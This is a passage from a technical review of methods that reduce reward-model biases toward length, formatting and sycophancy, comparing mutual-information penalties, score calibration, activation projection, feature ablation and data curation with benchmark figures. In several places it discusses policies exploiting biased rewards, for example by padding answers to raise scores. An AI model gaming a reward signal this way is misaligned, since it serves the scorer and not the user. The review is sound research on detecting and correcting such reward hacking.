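About 2% of the data was enough to create a strong preference, presumably because only formatting could explain those labels. DIR removed the preference almost completely, but so did Zhang and colleagues' correction, which penalises linear correlation. This experiment therefore gives no evidence that minimising mutual information removes more of the bias than penalising linear correlation does.

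The two methods differ more on RewardBench. In the category where all methods did best, DIR scored 93.0, against 97.2 for Zhang and colleagues' correction and 98.3 for ordinary training. In the other three categories, DIR beat the correction by 2.5 to 7.3 points. Oddly, training without the added pairs gave the worst results in all four categories, as much as 7.6 points below ordinary training. Li and colleagues conclude that filtering out these pairs damages the reward model. But pairs that differ only in formatting provide little information about quality, so the drop may have occurred because the benchmark favours formatting or because results vary widely between training runs. If results vary that much, DIR's gains on the same benchmark are less certain too.

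### Two penalties at once

DIR can penalise several biases by giving each its own classifier. Li and colleagues tested this on length and the planted phrase together, with the phrase attached to the chosen answer 70% of the time.

| Pairs with the phrase | Measure | Ordinary | Length penalty | Phrase penalty | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | RM-Bench Hard split | 39.9% | 44.3% | – | 46.9% |
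| 40% | Score–length correlation | 0.48 | 0.42 | – | 0.44 |
| 40% | Accuracy with the phrase on the rejected answer | 82.6% | – | 88.6% | 84.4% |
| 80% | RM-Bench Hard split | 37.6% | 44.8% | – | 45.2% |
| 80% | Score–length correlation | 0.47 | 0.41 | – | 0.42 |
| 80% | Accuracy with the phrase on the rejected answer | 79.7% | – | 86.2% | 85.1% |

Using both penalties together beat ordinary training in every comparison, but each penalty made the other less effective against its target. At 40%, adding the length penalty erased 4.2 of the 6.0 points that the phrase penalty had gained. Li and colleagues call this a controlled trade-off. They don't report phrase results for the model trained with only the length penalty, which would show whether suppressing length alone made the reward model rely more on the phrase.

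### Without a separate reward model

The same penalty can be added to DPO, where the language model's own representation replaces the reward model's. Li and colleagues did this and trained two models on about 10,900 pairs intended to make answers sound more human. On ArenaHard, the policies trained with the penalty won 45.3% and 49.1% of comparisons with their starting models, compared with 38.6% and 44.1% for plain DPO and 41.0% and 46.6% for an existing length-controlled version of DPO. The penalty reduced the decline in performance, but none of the six policies beat its starting model.

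The reported benchmark gain for one of these models is too large. The paper lists averages of 53.28 for plain DPO and 60.12 with the penalty, a rise of 6.84 points, but the nine scores behind the second figure average 56.34, so the rise is 3.06 points. The other model's averages are calculated correctly and rise from 64.86 to 65.95.

### The cost of naming a bias

A program can label length by counting words, and it can label bold text or the phrase "Yes, you are right." by searching for them. Real sycophancy has no fixed wording, and whether agreement is sycophantic depends on whether the user was right. A developer would need people or a language model to judge which answer in each pair flatters more, and the classifier would learn their mistakes too. If the labellers missed a subtle form of flattery, DIR would not discourage the reward model from rewarding it. Li and colleagues' experiment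 doesn't test the effect of labelling errors, because its labels were perfect by construction.

*GUARD*, a 2025 paper, also minimises mutual information between rewards and named attributes, but its attributes are sensitive categories that are already labelled, and it uses adversarial training. It reports nearly neutral results on two tests of social stereotypes and extends the method to 19 categories in PKU-SafeRLHF. Independence is easier to defend as a goal for social groups than for length, because the group a sentence mentions usually has no bearing on its quality, whereas the length of an answer often does.

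All published results for DIR come from the team that designed it, and there appears to be no independent replication yet. Later work hasn't always included it as a baseline. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) also start from predefined attributes, but they compare their method with two other kinds of retraining instead of DIR. A useful replication would train policies at several values of $\lambda$, since nobody has trained one at the value that removed most of the dependence on style.

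## Can a learned bias be corrected in the scores or inside the model?

DIR requires training a reward model, but many developers use one that another team has published. They can adjust its scores or edit its activations, the internal numbers from which it computes a score. Other methods retrain the reward model with a separate output for length. None of these methods estimates mutual information.

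### Subtracting length from the score

The simplest correction charges a fixed price for every character:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - 0.001\,|y|,$$

where $|y|$ is the number of characters in the answer. An answer that is 1,000 characters longer than its rival must then earn 1 extra point to draw level. Whether that is a lot depends on the reward model. When Fein and colleagues scored the answers in RewardBench 2, good answers led bad ones by an average of 10.7 points with the larger Skywork Qwen model and by 0.005 points with the old DeBERTa model. The same price would hardly affect the first model and would swamp the second.

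Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, estimate the length penalty from the scores. They assume that each score is the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length. They fit a smooth curve of score against length across many answers, then subtract the curve's value at each answer's length from that answer's score. They compute each value by fitting a straight line to answers of similar length, giving the nearest ones the most weight, and then refitting with less weight on outliers. The method needs no preference labels, and one processor can calibrate 300,000 answers in 30 seconds. Across 33 reward models, it raised accuracy on RewardBench by an average of 3.1 points, compared with 2.2 for the fixed penalty. The change for individual models ranged from −1.0 to 9.2 points.

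Calibration relies on the assumption that true quality is unrelated to length. If quality rises by 0.2 points per 100 words and the bias adds another 0.3, the fitted curve rises by 0.5, and calibration removes all of it, including the 0.2 that reflects quality. Enforcing marginal independence has the same drawback.

Calibrating on answers pooled from different prompts can also create a bias against longer answers. Suppose refusals average 50 words and 0 points, recipes average 450 words and 2 points, and length has no effect among answers to the same prompt. The pooled curve rises by half a point per 100 words, so after calibration a 500-word recipe scores half a point less than an equally good 400-word one. Fein and colleagues found signs of this on AlpacaEval. Calibration cut the average size of the pooled correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same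 prompt, however, the average size rose from 0.10 to 0.12, and the correlation changed from positive to negative for all three Skywork models.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) tested both corrections on RM-Bench with two 2024 reward models, FsfairX and the smaller GRM. The values in the last column come from the rough model in the section on surface features, averaged over the Easy and Hard splits.

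| Reward model | Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Estimated effect of style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | None | 86.7% | 71.5% | 45.7% | 1.02 |
| GRM | Fixed price | 84.0% | 71.6% | 51.3% | 0.80 |
| GRM | Calibration | 69.5% | 70.2% | 67.0% | 0.06 |
| FsfairX | None | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 1.02 |
| FsfairX | Fixed price | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% | 0.58 |
| FsfairX | Calibration | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | −0.50 |

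A reward model that relies less on style should lose some of the advantage that style gives it on Easy, although Shinoda and colleagues count this loss as a drawback. By the estimate in the last column, calibration almost exactly removed GRM's reliance on style but overcorrected FsfairX, which now favours the plainer answer. Accuracy on Normal fell by less than two points for both models.

They also used the corrected reward models to label answers, then trained two language models on those labels with DPO. In all four combinations of reward model and language model, the fixed penalty on length gave the highest length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, but a lower raw win rate than no correction. With GRM and a Llama model, the length-controlled rate rose from 37.5% to 44.5%, the raw rate fell from 47.5% to 40.2%, and answers became 28% shorter. The raw rates could exaggerate the loss in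 quality, because the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, may itself be biased towards longer answers.

### Giving length its own output

Historically, the first methods to change the reward model itself used a product of experts, in which two models predict the same label and the developer multiplies their probabilities. If one expert puts the first answer ahead by $a$ points and the other by $b$, then

$$\frac{\sigma(a)\,\sigma(b)}{\sigma(a)\,\sigma(b) + \sigma(-a)\,\sigma(-b)} = \sigma(a+b),$$

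so multiplying probabilities amounts to adding scores. *Loose Lips Sink Ships* (2023) applied the idea to length. One expert learns the preference for length, the other learns the rest, and the developer discards the length expert after training. In the earlier example of annotators with a habit of favouring length, the length expert can supply the whole 0.41-point gap.

The ranking loss depends only on the sum, so it doesn't force the experts to specialize this way. *ODIN* (2024) adds such a constraint to a single network with one output for quality and one for length. Additional loss terms push the length output to correlate with the number of tokens and the quality output not to. Only the quality output is used to train the policy. ODIN is the method with separate outputs that Bu and colleagues tested on WebGPT, where it cut the correlation between score and length from 0.51 to −0.07 but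 also lowered accuracy.

Their own method, Adaptive Length Bias Mitigation (ALBM), keeps both outputs and adds a third that reads only the prompt:

$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + g(x)\,\ell(x,y).$$

Here $q$ is the quality output, $\ell$ is the length output, and $g(x)$ sets how much length counts for this prompt. Besides the ranking loss, training minimises

$$|\rho(q, L)| - \rho(\ell, L) + |w_q \cdot w_\ell|,$$

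with a coefficient on each part. $L$ is the answer's length, $\rho$ is the linear correlation within a batch, and $w_q$ and $w_\ell$ are the two outputs' weights, which the last term keeps perpendicular. If a request for a full explanation has $g = 1$, a half-point lead on the length output adds half a point to the score. If a factual question has $g = 0$, the lead adds nothing.

ALBM ranked 63.2% of pairs correctly, one percentage point more than the uncorrected reward model. The policy trained on ALBM wrote answers averaging 228 tokens, 33 fewer than the uncorrected model's policy, and GPT-4o preferred the ALBM policy's answers 37% to 28%. ODIN's policy lost the same comparison, 28% to 31%.

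The weakness is that $g$ is learned from the same labels as everything else, so it is high for prompts on which annotators reward length, whatever their reason. If annotators skim legal advice and pick the longer answer, $g$ will be high for legal questions. Bu and colleagues show that ALBM's reliance on length varies across four topics much as human ratings do, but this would happen whether the annotators valued the detail or were only impressed by it.

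*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, which Fein and colleagues group with Huang and colleagues' calibration, also models the relation between length and reward explicitly and allows it to be non-linear. A curve can represent a bonus that levels off after a few hundred words, while a fixed amount of reward per character can't. But it's still impossible to tell from the curve's shape alone how much of the bonus the longer answers deserved.

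### Penalising several features at once

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, penalise several features together. Their method, PRISM (unrelated to the dataset of that name), counts characters, measures variety of vocabulary, and has GPT-4o rate properties such as sycophancy from 0 to 10. A kernel, a function that measures similarity, then compares the chosen and rejected answers:

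$$K = \sum_j a_j \exp\!\left(-\frac{(\Phi_j(y_c) - \Phi_j(y_r))^2}{\omega_j^2}\right).$$

$\Phi_j$ is the value of feature $j$, $\omega_j$ sets how quickly similarity fades, and the weights $a_j$ add up to 1. $K$ is 1 if the answers match on every feature and close to 0 if they differ widely on all of them. The training loss is

$$-\log\sigma(\Delta r - \lambda_1 K) + \lambda_2 \sum_j \rho_j^2,$$

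where $\Delta r$ is the chosen answer's lead and $\rho_j$ the linear correlation between scores and feature $j$ within a batch. The kernel demands a bigger lead on pairs that match in length and tone, where those features can't explain the label. This is a gentle push, because $\lambda_1$ never exceeds 0.1. On a matched pair with tied scores, it strengthens the pressure to separate them by only 5%. The squared correlations discourage the model from using a feature at all.

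Ye and colleagues report that scores on RM-Bench have correlations close to zero with length, tone and sycophancy. Yet accuracy was 90.6% on Easy, 76.3% on Normal and 46.9% on Hard, which implies a style effect of 1.20, the same as for the ordinary reward model in Li and colleagues' experiment. The comparison is rough because the two models had different training data. But a model that ignored style would not score below chance on Hard, 29 points under its Normal score. PRISM's features don't include Markdown, so the model may have kept its preference for formatting. The features do include GPT-4o's ratings of creativity and helpfulness, which are odd to penalize because a good reward model's scores should correlate with helpfulness.

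### Removing a direction from the activations

The last layer of a reward model represents each answer as a long list of numbers $h$, which can be treated as a point in space. Fein and colleagues look for a direction in that space that corresponds to the bias. For length, they use pairs of correct mathematics solutions, one concise and one padded. The direction is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1:

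$$p = \frac{\bar h_{\text{padded}} - \bar h_{\text{concise}}}{\lVert \bar h_{\text{padded}} - \bar h_{\text{concise}} \rVert}.$$

They then remove each answer's component along it, an operation called null-space projection:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p,$$

usually with $\alpha = 1$. The reward model's weights don't change.

Suppose a representation has only two numbers, and padded solutions average $(3, 5)$ while concise ones average $(0, 1)$. The difference is $(3, 4)$, which has length 5, so $p = (0.6, 0.8)$. Suppose also that the score is the first number plus half the second.

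| Answer | $h$ | $p \cdot h$ | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, concise | (2, 1) | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Correct, padded | (5, 5) | 7.0 | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| Wrong, concise | (−2, 1) | −0.4 | −1.5 | −1.1 |
| Wrong, padded | (1, 5) | 4.6 | 3.5 | −1.1 |

Before the projection, the padded wrong answer scores higher than the concise correct one. Afterwards, padding has no effect and both correct answers score higher than the wrong ones. But the projection also shrinks the correct answer's lead over a wrong answer of the same length from 4 points to 1.6, because correct and wrong answers differed partly along $p$.

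When the score is a weighted sum $w \cdot h$, the edit is the same as subtracting $\alpha\,(w \cdot p)(p \cdot h)$ from the score. This is another length deduction, but it uses the network's internal measure of verbosity, $p \cdot h$, instead of the character count, and the model's own weights set the rate through $w \cdot p$. If a reward model penalises long answers, $w \cdot p$ is negative and the deduction becomes a bonus. The same edit can therefore correct both old models that favour length and new ones that penalise it.

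The table shows how often each model ranked a correct solution above an incorrect one in the mathematics test.

| Reward model | Concise correct: before → after | Padded correct: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Ai2 Llama 8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
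| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

The Ai2 model's gap between concise and padded solutions shrank from 25 points to about 6. The projection removed the DeBERTa model's preference for length but left it unable to do the task.

The same directions also worked on RewardBench 2, whose prompts are much more varied. The DeBERTa model's rank correlation between length and score fell from 0.61 to 0.07, while average accuracy across the five models fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. For the newer models, the pooled correlation rose slightly, as expected if the edit gives points back to long answers.

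Fein and colleagues then tested best-of-64 selection. For AlpacaEval, they built new directions from the two longest and two shortest of 64 answers to each of 293 prompts outside the test set. On the test prompts, the average absolute correlation between score and length within a prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04. After adjustment for length, four of the five edited models chose better answers than their unedited versions, with win rates from 51.5% to 54.4%, but the Ai2 model's win rate was only 46.2%. Its long and short examples differed in content as well as wordiness, so its direction may have included useful detail. On GSM8K, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, almost entirely because the DeBERTa model improved from 32.8% to 36.4%.

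Projection also cut the average penalty for hedging a correct answer from 22.6 points of accuracy to about zero, but it weakened some justified preference for confident answers. On mathematics questions that the Skywork Llama model got right, it scored the plain correct answer above the hedged one every time before the edit and 60% of the time afterward.

The right projection strength varies between models. Fein and colleagues attached "low", "medium" or "high" confidence labels to correct answers and measured how well the label a model scored highest correlated with whether the model could identify the correct answer. For the larger Skywork Qwen model, full projection raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39, but $\alpha = 1.5$ eliminated it. For the Skywork Llama model, full projection lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13, and half strength left it roughly unchanged. A developer therefore needs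 some questions with known answers to choose $\alpha$.

### Switching off features and neurons

Activations can be edited more finely with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few active features from a very large set. Many of these features respond to something recognisable. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) reused autoencoders that other researchers had trained on Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4.1 mini wrote 500 pairs of answers with the same words, one with Markdown and one without. Sun and colleagues ranked each feature by its average difference in activation between the two versions, divided by the variability of that difference, so that features with a strong and steady response to Markdown came first. They set the top ten to zero whenever the reward model scored an answer. One of the features they found responds to the double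 asterisks that mark bold text.

On RM-Bench, this raised accuracy on the Hard split for all six Llama-based reward models, by 3.4 to 10.3 points (7.3 on average). Accuracy fell by 5.1 points on the Easy split and 1.0 on Normal. In the rough model, the average effect of style fell by about a third, from 1.08 to 0.72. Some of the change may be a side effect of the autoencoder, because passing a layer's activations through it shifted scores by 0.65 to 1.14 points even with every feature left on.

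Features chosen on one reward model partly transferred to others. When Sun and colleagues applied the Skywork model's features to a reward model from Ai2's Tulu 3 project, that model's Hard score rose from 33.9% to 62.3%. But its Easy score fell from 91.9% to 54.2% and its Normal score from 73.8% to 63.4%, so the edit also damaged its judgement of content.

Sun and colleagues argue that sparse features are necessary because a cruder edit failed. They averaged the difference between Markdown and plain activations at each layer and subtracted that vector from every answer, which reduced overall accuracy to between 48% and 60%. This needn't conflict with Fein and colleagues' results, because they used projection instead of subtraction. Projection removes only the component an answer has along $p$, so an answer without one is unchanged. Subtraction shifts every answer by the same amount, even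 plain ones with no Markdown to remove, and repeats the shift at every layer. A fair test would compare sparse features with projecting out the formatting direction, which Sun and colleagues' comparison doesn't include.

Shinoda and colleagues' method, Causal Intervention for Reward Models (CIRM), edits individual neurons. Using 500 examples from RewardBench, they correlate each neuron's activation with five features: length, paragraph breaks, word overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. They then fix the most strongly correlated neurons at their median values, so their activations no longer vary with these features. The edit covers 1.7% of the neurons in the reward model GRM and 0.09% in the reward model FsfairX.

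CIRM reportedly avoids the trade-off between Easy and Hard, but the main reason seems to be that it changes little. The effect of style went from 1.02 to 0.96 in GRM and from 1.02 to 1.06 in FsfairX. When the edited models labelled new preference data, GRM chose the longer answer 51.7% of the time instead of 54.9%, and FsfairX's rate stayed at 63%.

The policies trained on those labels had length-controlled win rates 0.4 to 4.4 points higher than without the edit. The gains for FsfairX were about 2 points, but none of its measured biases shrank noticeably, so these gains need another explanation, which may be ordinary variation between training runs.

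### When is a linear correction enough?

Several of these methods aim for zero linear correlation, which can hide a strong dependence. Suppose answers of 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 words are equally common, and a reward model gives them length bonuses of 0.4, 0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.4 points. The correlation between length and this U-shaped bonus is zero, as it was for the earlier reader who approved of only medium-length answers, but the mutual information is 1.52 bits.

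A policy could exploit this. If its answers are usually 400 words long, lengthening them to 500 raises the score by 0.3 points and shortening them to 300 lowers it by 0.1, so training would make them longer. Among answers of 300 to 500 words, the correlation between length and score is 0.96. A developer who checked only the original answers would find zero correlation and miss this bias.

The possibility that a bias is nonlinear in length is the best argument for mutual information. It counts against a fixed penalty per word, ODIN and PRISM's squared correlations, but not against calibration, which can fit a U-shaped curve. It is a weaker objection to projection than it first appears, because projection is linear in the activations, not in word count. A network can compute how far an answer is from 300 words and store the result as one of the activations in $h$. When the score is a weighted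 sum of those activations, any bias that affects it lies along some direction that a projection could remove, even if the bias is nonlinear in word count.

The developer still has to find that direction. In the U-shaped example, the 100-word and 500-word answers have the same bonus, so comparing the averages for long and short answers would miss it. DIR's longer-or-shorter label would also miss this U-shaped bias. Comparing extreme lengths with medium ones would find the direction.

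A single direction seems to capture most of the length bias. Fein and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the activations to tell padded solutions from concise ones. It scored between 0.84 and 1.00, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. After they removed one direction, a new classifier scored 0.51 on the Ai2 model but still scored 0.77 on the small Skywork Qwen model, so the Skywork model stores length along several directions.

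The recovery in accuracy on padded solutions is evidence that projection works, separate from the correlations, which can't rule out a leftover U-shaped preference. Li and colleagues' formatting test also supports linear methods, since a linear penalty did as well as DIR. For length and simple formatting, the advantage of mutual information over linear methods is therefore mostly theoretical so far. No study appears to have directly compared DIR and projection on the same reward model.

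### Why projection fails for sycophancy

For sycophancy, Fein and colleagues built the direction from answers that agreed or disagreed with a user's suggestion. The table shows the effect of removing this direction. "Wrongful agreement" means following a wrong suggestion on a question the model had got right without the suggestion, and "helpful agreement" means following a correct suggestion on a question it had got wrong.

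| Reward model and test | Wrongful agreement: before → after | Helpful agreement: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen 8B, BigBench | 36.5% → 16.0% | 57.0% → 16.8% |
| Ai2 Llama 8B, MMLU | 50.0% → 36.2% | 82.6% → 37.2% |
| Ai2 Llama 8B, mathematics | 75.6% → 88.7% | 96.3% → 27.6% |

In the first two rows, the edit reduced wrongful agreement but reduced helpful agreement by more. In the third row, it increased wrongful agreement and reduced helpful agreement.

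In the two-dimensional example, correct answers kept 1.6 points of their 4-point lead because part of their difference from incorrect answers lay outside the direction $p$. If the whole difference had lain along $p$, the projection would have reduced the lead to zero. Following a good or a bad suggestion moves an answer along the same "agrees with the user" direction, so removing that direction discards useful evidence from the user along with the flattery.

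A better direction would separate wrongful agreement from helpful agreement. Fein and colleagues mostly couldn't find one with linear classifiers, which scored between 0.49 and 0.77 across the five models. Padding looks much the same whatever the question, but whether agreement is a mistake depends on the facts of each case. A non-linear classifier might do better, but like DIR it would need labels showing which agreements were mistakes. A developer who had those labels could also add them to the training data.

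## Can the training data be changed so that the bias is not learned?

To counter a learned bias, a developer can select pairs more carefully, write new ones, or change how much each one counts, usually without modifying the network or the loss. Collecting more pairs from the same source won't remove the bias, because the new pairs have the same skew.

### Selecting better pairs

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) made the largest published effort to select better preference pairs. They gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million.

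People checked only a small part of this data. The first stage ran for eight rounds and produced about a million pairs. A language model wrote notes on each pair, covering the type of task, how objective and controversial the choice was, what the user wanted, and how to judge the answers. For some pairs, human annotators corrected these notes and then chose the better answer. They had to check facts with a search engine and have code run before judging it. They could consult language models but had to make the decision themselves.

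Language models labelled the rest. In each round, the team trained a reward model on the machine-labelled pairs and tested it on the human-labelled ones. For each test pair the reward model ranked wrongly, a program fetched eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool. For each pair it ranked correctly with probability $p$, the program fetched $8(1-p)$ similar pairs, rounded up, which meant one pair if the reward model was confident and four if it was barely right. Several language models then voted on the new pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs as examples. This concentrated the new labels where the reward model was weakest.

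The second stage covered the remaining tens of millions of pairs and involved no people. If the best reward model from the first stage confidently predicted a pair's existing label, the pair stayed in the dataset without further checks. Language models and another reward model trained only on human-checked pairs helped to filter the rest.

Liu and colleagues then trained eight reward models with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, averaged 70.9% over seven benchmarks, almost the same as their earlier 27-billion-parameter model (71.2%). The table compares two reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B, one of which Wang and colleagues trained on the older Skywork data. The last two columns come from the rough model of RM-Bench in the section on surface features.

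| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | Estimated effect of correctness | Estimated effect of style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older Skywork data, about 75,000 pairs | 86.2% | 71.5% | 46.6% | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Curated data, 26 million pairs | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% | 2.94 | 0.81 |

Accuracy on the Hard split rose by 40 points, but the estimated effect of style fell by less than a fifth. Most of the improvement seems to come from better recognition of correct answers, and correctness now has more than three times the effect of style. The estimates are less reliable when accuracy is close to 100%. If they are roughly right, a policy could still earn a higher reward by adding formatting whenever two answers are equally correct.

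Selecting pairs by agreement also preserves any habit that the first-stage annotators and language models share, because the reward model learns it and is then used to select other pairs that fit it. Curation can also go too far, and Fein and colleagues give this as the reason three models from this series penalise padded but correct mathematics solutions.

### Rewriting the answers

Curation can't add comparisons that are missing from the data. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) creates them with two kinds of rewrite. The first changes an answer's length by adding or cutting filler while keeping its meaning, and the second makes the content worse at the same length, for example by removing details or changing facts. GPT-4o-mini produced about 945,000 new comparisons from 50,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was longer. A classifier then checked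 whether each rewrite had kept or changed the meaning as intended.

The same-meaning rewrites show where length decided a reward model's choice. Suppose the model prefers a long answer A to a short answer B. Kim and colleagues shorten A to B's length to make A′. If the model prefers B to A′, its original preference probably came from A's length. They flag a pair when more than half of such comparisons reverse the preference, which happened for 47% of pairs. For the flagged pairs, they train the reward model to prefer B to A′, and to prefer A to a worse answer of the same length.

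The new label "B beats A′" comes from a reference reward model, not from a person. If that model scores content badly, its mistakes become training data, and the accuracy results give some reason for concern. Kim and colleagues tested a retrained model on answer pairs from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, using pairs in which people had preferred a much shorter answer. Accuracy rose from 24.9% to 49.3%, but guessing would score 50%. Average accuracy on RewardBench was near chance both before retraining (48.6%) and after (50.6%). Retraining removed most of the model's preference for length but left it little better at judging quality, which it could barely do before.

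The resulting policy did better than expected from these figures. Its length-controlled win rate against a Llama 2 chatbot was 37.2%, compared with 19.0% for a policy trained on the original reward model, and its answers were 45% shorter. Brevity alone can't explain the higher win rate, because a policy trained with ODIN wrote even shorter answers and won only 12.2% of the time. The worsened answers may have trained the reward model to detect missing details that the benchmarks rarely test.

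*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents Crome, a method that specifies the properties of a good answer, whereas Kim and colleagues had to specify length as the problem. In Crome, a language model lists what matters for a given question, such as factual accuracy or relevance. It then rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in one of these respects, and the direction of the change determines which version is labeled as better.

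A more accurate rewrite may also be longer, so the reward model could still learn from these pairs to prefer longer answers. Crome therefore adds pairs of answers matched with an unrelated question and labels each pair a tie. For example, a brief answer and a padded answer about freezing rice are equally useless to someone who asked about tax, so the reward model should score them equally.

Crome improved average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4%, with larger gains in safety (13.2%) and reasoning (7.2%). Wang and colleagues note that its designers didn't test it on RM-Bench, so its effect on style is hard to compare with that of other methods. The ties also leave a loophole, because a network could learn to score all irrelevant answers equally and still give longer relevant answers higher scores.

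### Finding a bias and planting it in the worse answer

In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) look for biases that nobody has named. They train a small language model, the explainer, to describe what a reward model likes about the higher-scoring of two answers. A description passes if adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer raises that answer's score and removing it from the higher-scoring answer lowers that answer's score. They then train the explainer further on the descriptions that pass. For the reward model FsfairX, this training raised the share of descriptions that passed from 32% to 48%.

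To find biases, He and colleagues run the explainer on 50 pairs. They keep descriptions that pass both tests and come from pairs where the reward model disagreed with the human choice. Another language model then merges and filters these descriptions. For a reward model built on Mistral 7B, this left six suspected biases: padding, polished wording, repeating the user's details, straying into related topics, assertive phrasing, and precise-sounding statements of uncertainty.

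One of their example prompts illustrates the next steps. A user writes that a model used to be 68% accurate, should reach about 70% after an update, and varies by about 2 points between runs, then asks what performance to expect. Suppose an annotator preferred the answer "About 70%, though a single run could land between 68% and 72%" to "You can expect around 70% accuracy."

1. GPT-4o pads the rejected answer with a second sentence that begins "In other words" and repeats the 70% figure.
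2. A separate GPT-4o call checks that the preferred answer is still better and that only the rejected one contains padding. If either check fails, the pair is out.
3. The reward model trains on the preferred answer against the padded one.

Suppose the reward model gives the preferred answer 2.0, the plain rejected answer 1.5 and the padded version 2.3. It ranks the original pair correctly, with a loss of 0.47 nats, but in the new pair it ranks the padded version above the preferred answer, with a loss of 0.85 nats. Training can reduce the second loss by lowering the reward for padding or by raising the reward for stating the range.

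He and colleagues made between 528 and 811 such pairs for each of three reward models and mixed them with an equal number of ordinary pairs. As a control, they trained the same models on the same total number of pairs, all of them ordinary. The table shows accuracy on two tests of susceptibility to superficial features.

| Reward model | Test | Original | Ordinary pairs only | With planted biases |
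|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | RewardHackBench | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| FsfairX | JudgeBiasBench | 62.6% | 65.1% | 70.4% |
| Mistral 7B | RewardHackBench | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| Mistral 7B | JudgeBiasBench | 69.0% | 70.1% | 74.5% |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen 1.7B | RewardHackBench | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen 1.7B | JudgeBiasBench | 75.8% | 76.4% | 76.6% |

On RewardHackBench, ordinary data alone produced 60–70% of the improvement. The planted biases mattered more on JudgeBiasBench, at least for FsfairX and the Mistral model. The Skywork model, which had already been trained on curated data, gained little from either the ordinary data or the planted biases. General accuracy on a third benchmark, JudgeBench, changed by less than two points in every case.

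The filter keeps only pairs in which the behaviour appears in the rejected answer and not in the preferred one, so the behaviour always predicts rejection in the new data. The reward model may then learn to penalise the behaviour instead of ignoring it. Penalising padding would do little harm, but precise statements of uncertainty are sometimes the best part of an answer, as in the preferred answer above.

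### Adding ties

A tie avoids this one-sided signal. Suppose the developer pairs the plain 70% answer with its padded version and labels each as the winner half the time. If $d$ is the padded version's score minus the plain version's, the average Bradley-Terry loss is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(d) + \log\sigma(-d)\big] = \log\!\big(2\cosh(d/2)\big),$$

and its slope is $\tfrac{1}{2}\tanh(d/2)$. The slope is positive when the padded version leads, negative when the plain one leads, and zero only when their scores are equal. Training therefore pushes the difference towards zero from either side. In the example, $d$ is 0.8 and the loss is 0.77 nats. The loss reaches its minimum of 0.69 at $d = 0$. If the reward model had learned to penalise padding, the same tie would raise the padded version's score.

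Removing a bias may take many ties, because the model still learns the bias from the ordinary pairs. In the earlier example, where the reward model recognised the more useful answer in three pairs out of four, the formula gave length a weight of 0.31. If the developer adds one tie, with a typical difference in length, for every ordinary pair, the weight on length falls to 0.15 and the weight on quality rises slightly, from 0.55 to 0.57. With nine ties per ordinary pair, the weight on length is 0.03.

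In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues look for the ties that help most. They first train a model on ordinary pairs and use it to score both answers in each candidate tie. If the scores are equal, the slope of the loss is zero and the model learns nothing from the tie. Their simpler rule keeps the ties with the largest score gaps. If the spurious differences between answers follow a suitable normal distribution, the expected benefit of a tie with score gap $d$ is proportional to $d\tanh(d/2)$, so a tie with a gap of 2 has about 76 times the expected benefit of one with a gap of 0.2.

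A more exact rule estimates each tie's influence, which is how much the model's reliance on spurious features would change if the tie were added and all the weights readjusted. This can identify ties that would increase that reliance, but it requires a gradient for every tie and an estimate of the loss's curvature. The simpler rule requires only the scores and did about as well in most experiments.

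Moya and colleagues tested both rules by training a small Llama model with DPO on two tasks. One was the task of choosing between hotels. In the other, the safer of two answers was always preferred and usually contained more copies of an emoji. They reversed these correlations in the test data. On the hotel task, accuracy was 92.1% after training with 500 ties picked by the simpler rule and 74.6% with 500 random ties. On the emoji task, the accuracies were 68.4% and 59.3%.

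Both tasks allowed exact ties because a program can remove emojis or swap irrelevant hotel details without affecting quality. Exact ties are harder to create with natural answers. If deleting a list also deletes useful steps, a good reward model will score the two versions far apart, and the simpler rule will select this false tie as one of the most valuable. Training on it would teach the model to ignore the missing steps, so a developer would need to check the selected ties especially carefully.

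### Changing how much each pair counts

Patterning reweights the existing training pairs without adding new answers. Wang and colleagues estimate how each pair affects a reward model's losses on a benchmark, then use those estimates to calculate the weights that should produce the losses they want.

They start with a reward model trained in the ordinary way on the older Skywork data. A sampling program makes many small random changes to its weights while keeping it close to the trained solution. For each training pair $j$ and benchmark split $i$, they calculate

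$$\chi_{ij} = -\mathrm{Cov}(\phi_i,\ \ell_j - L),$$

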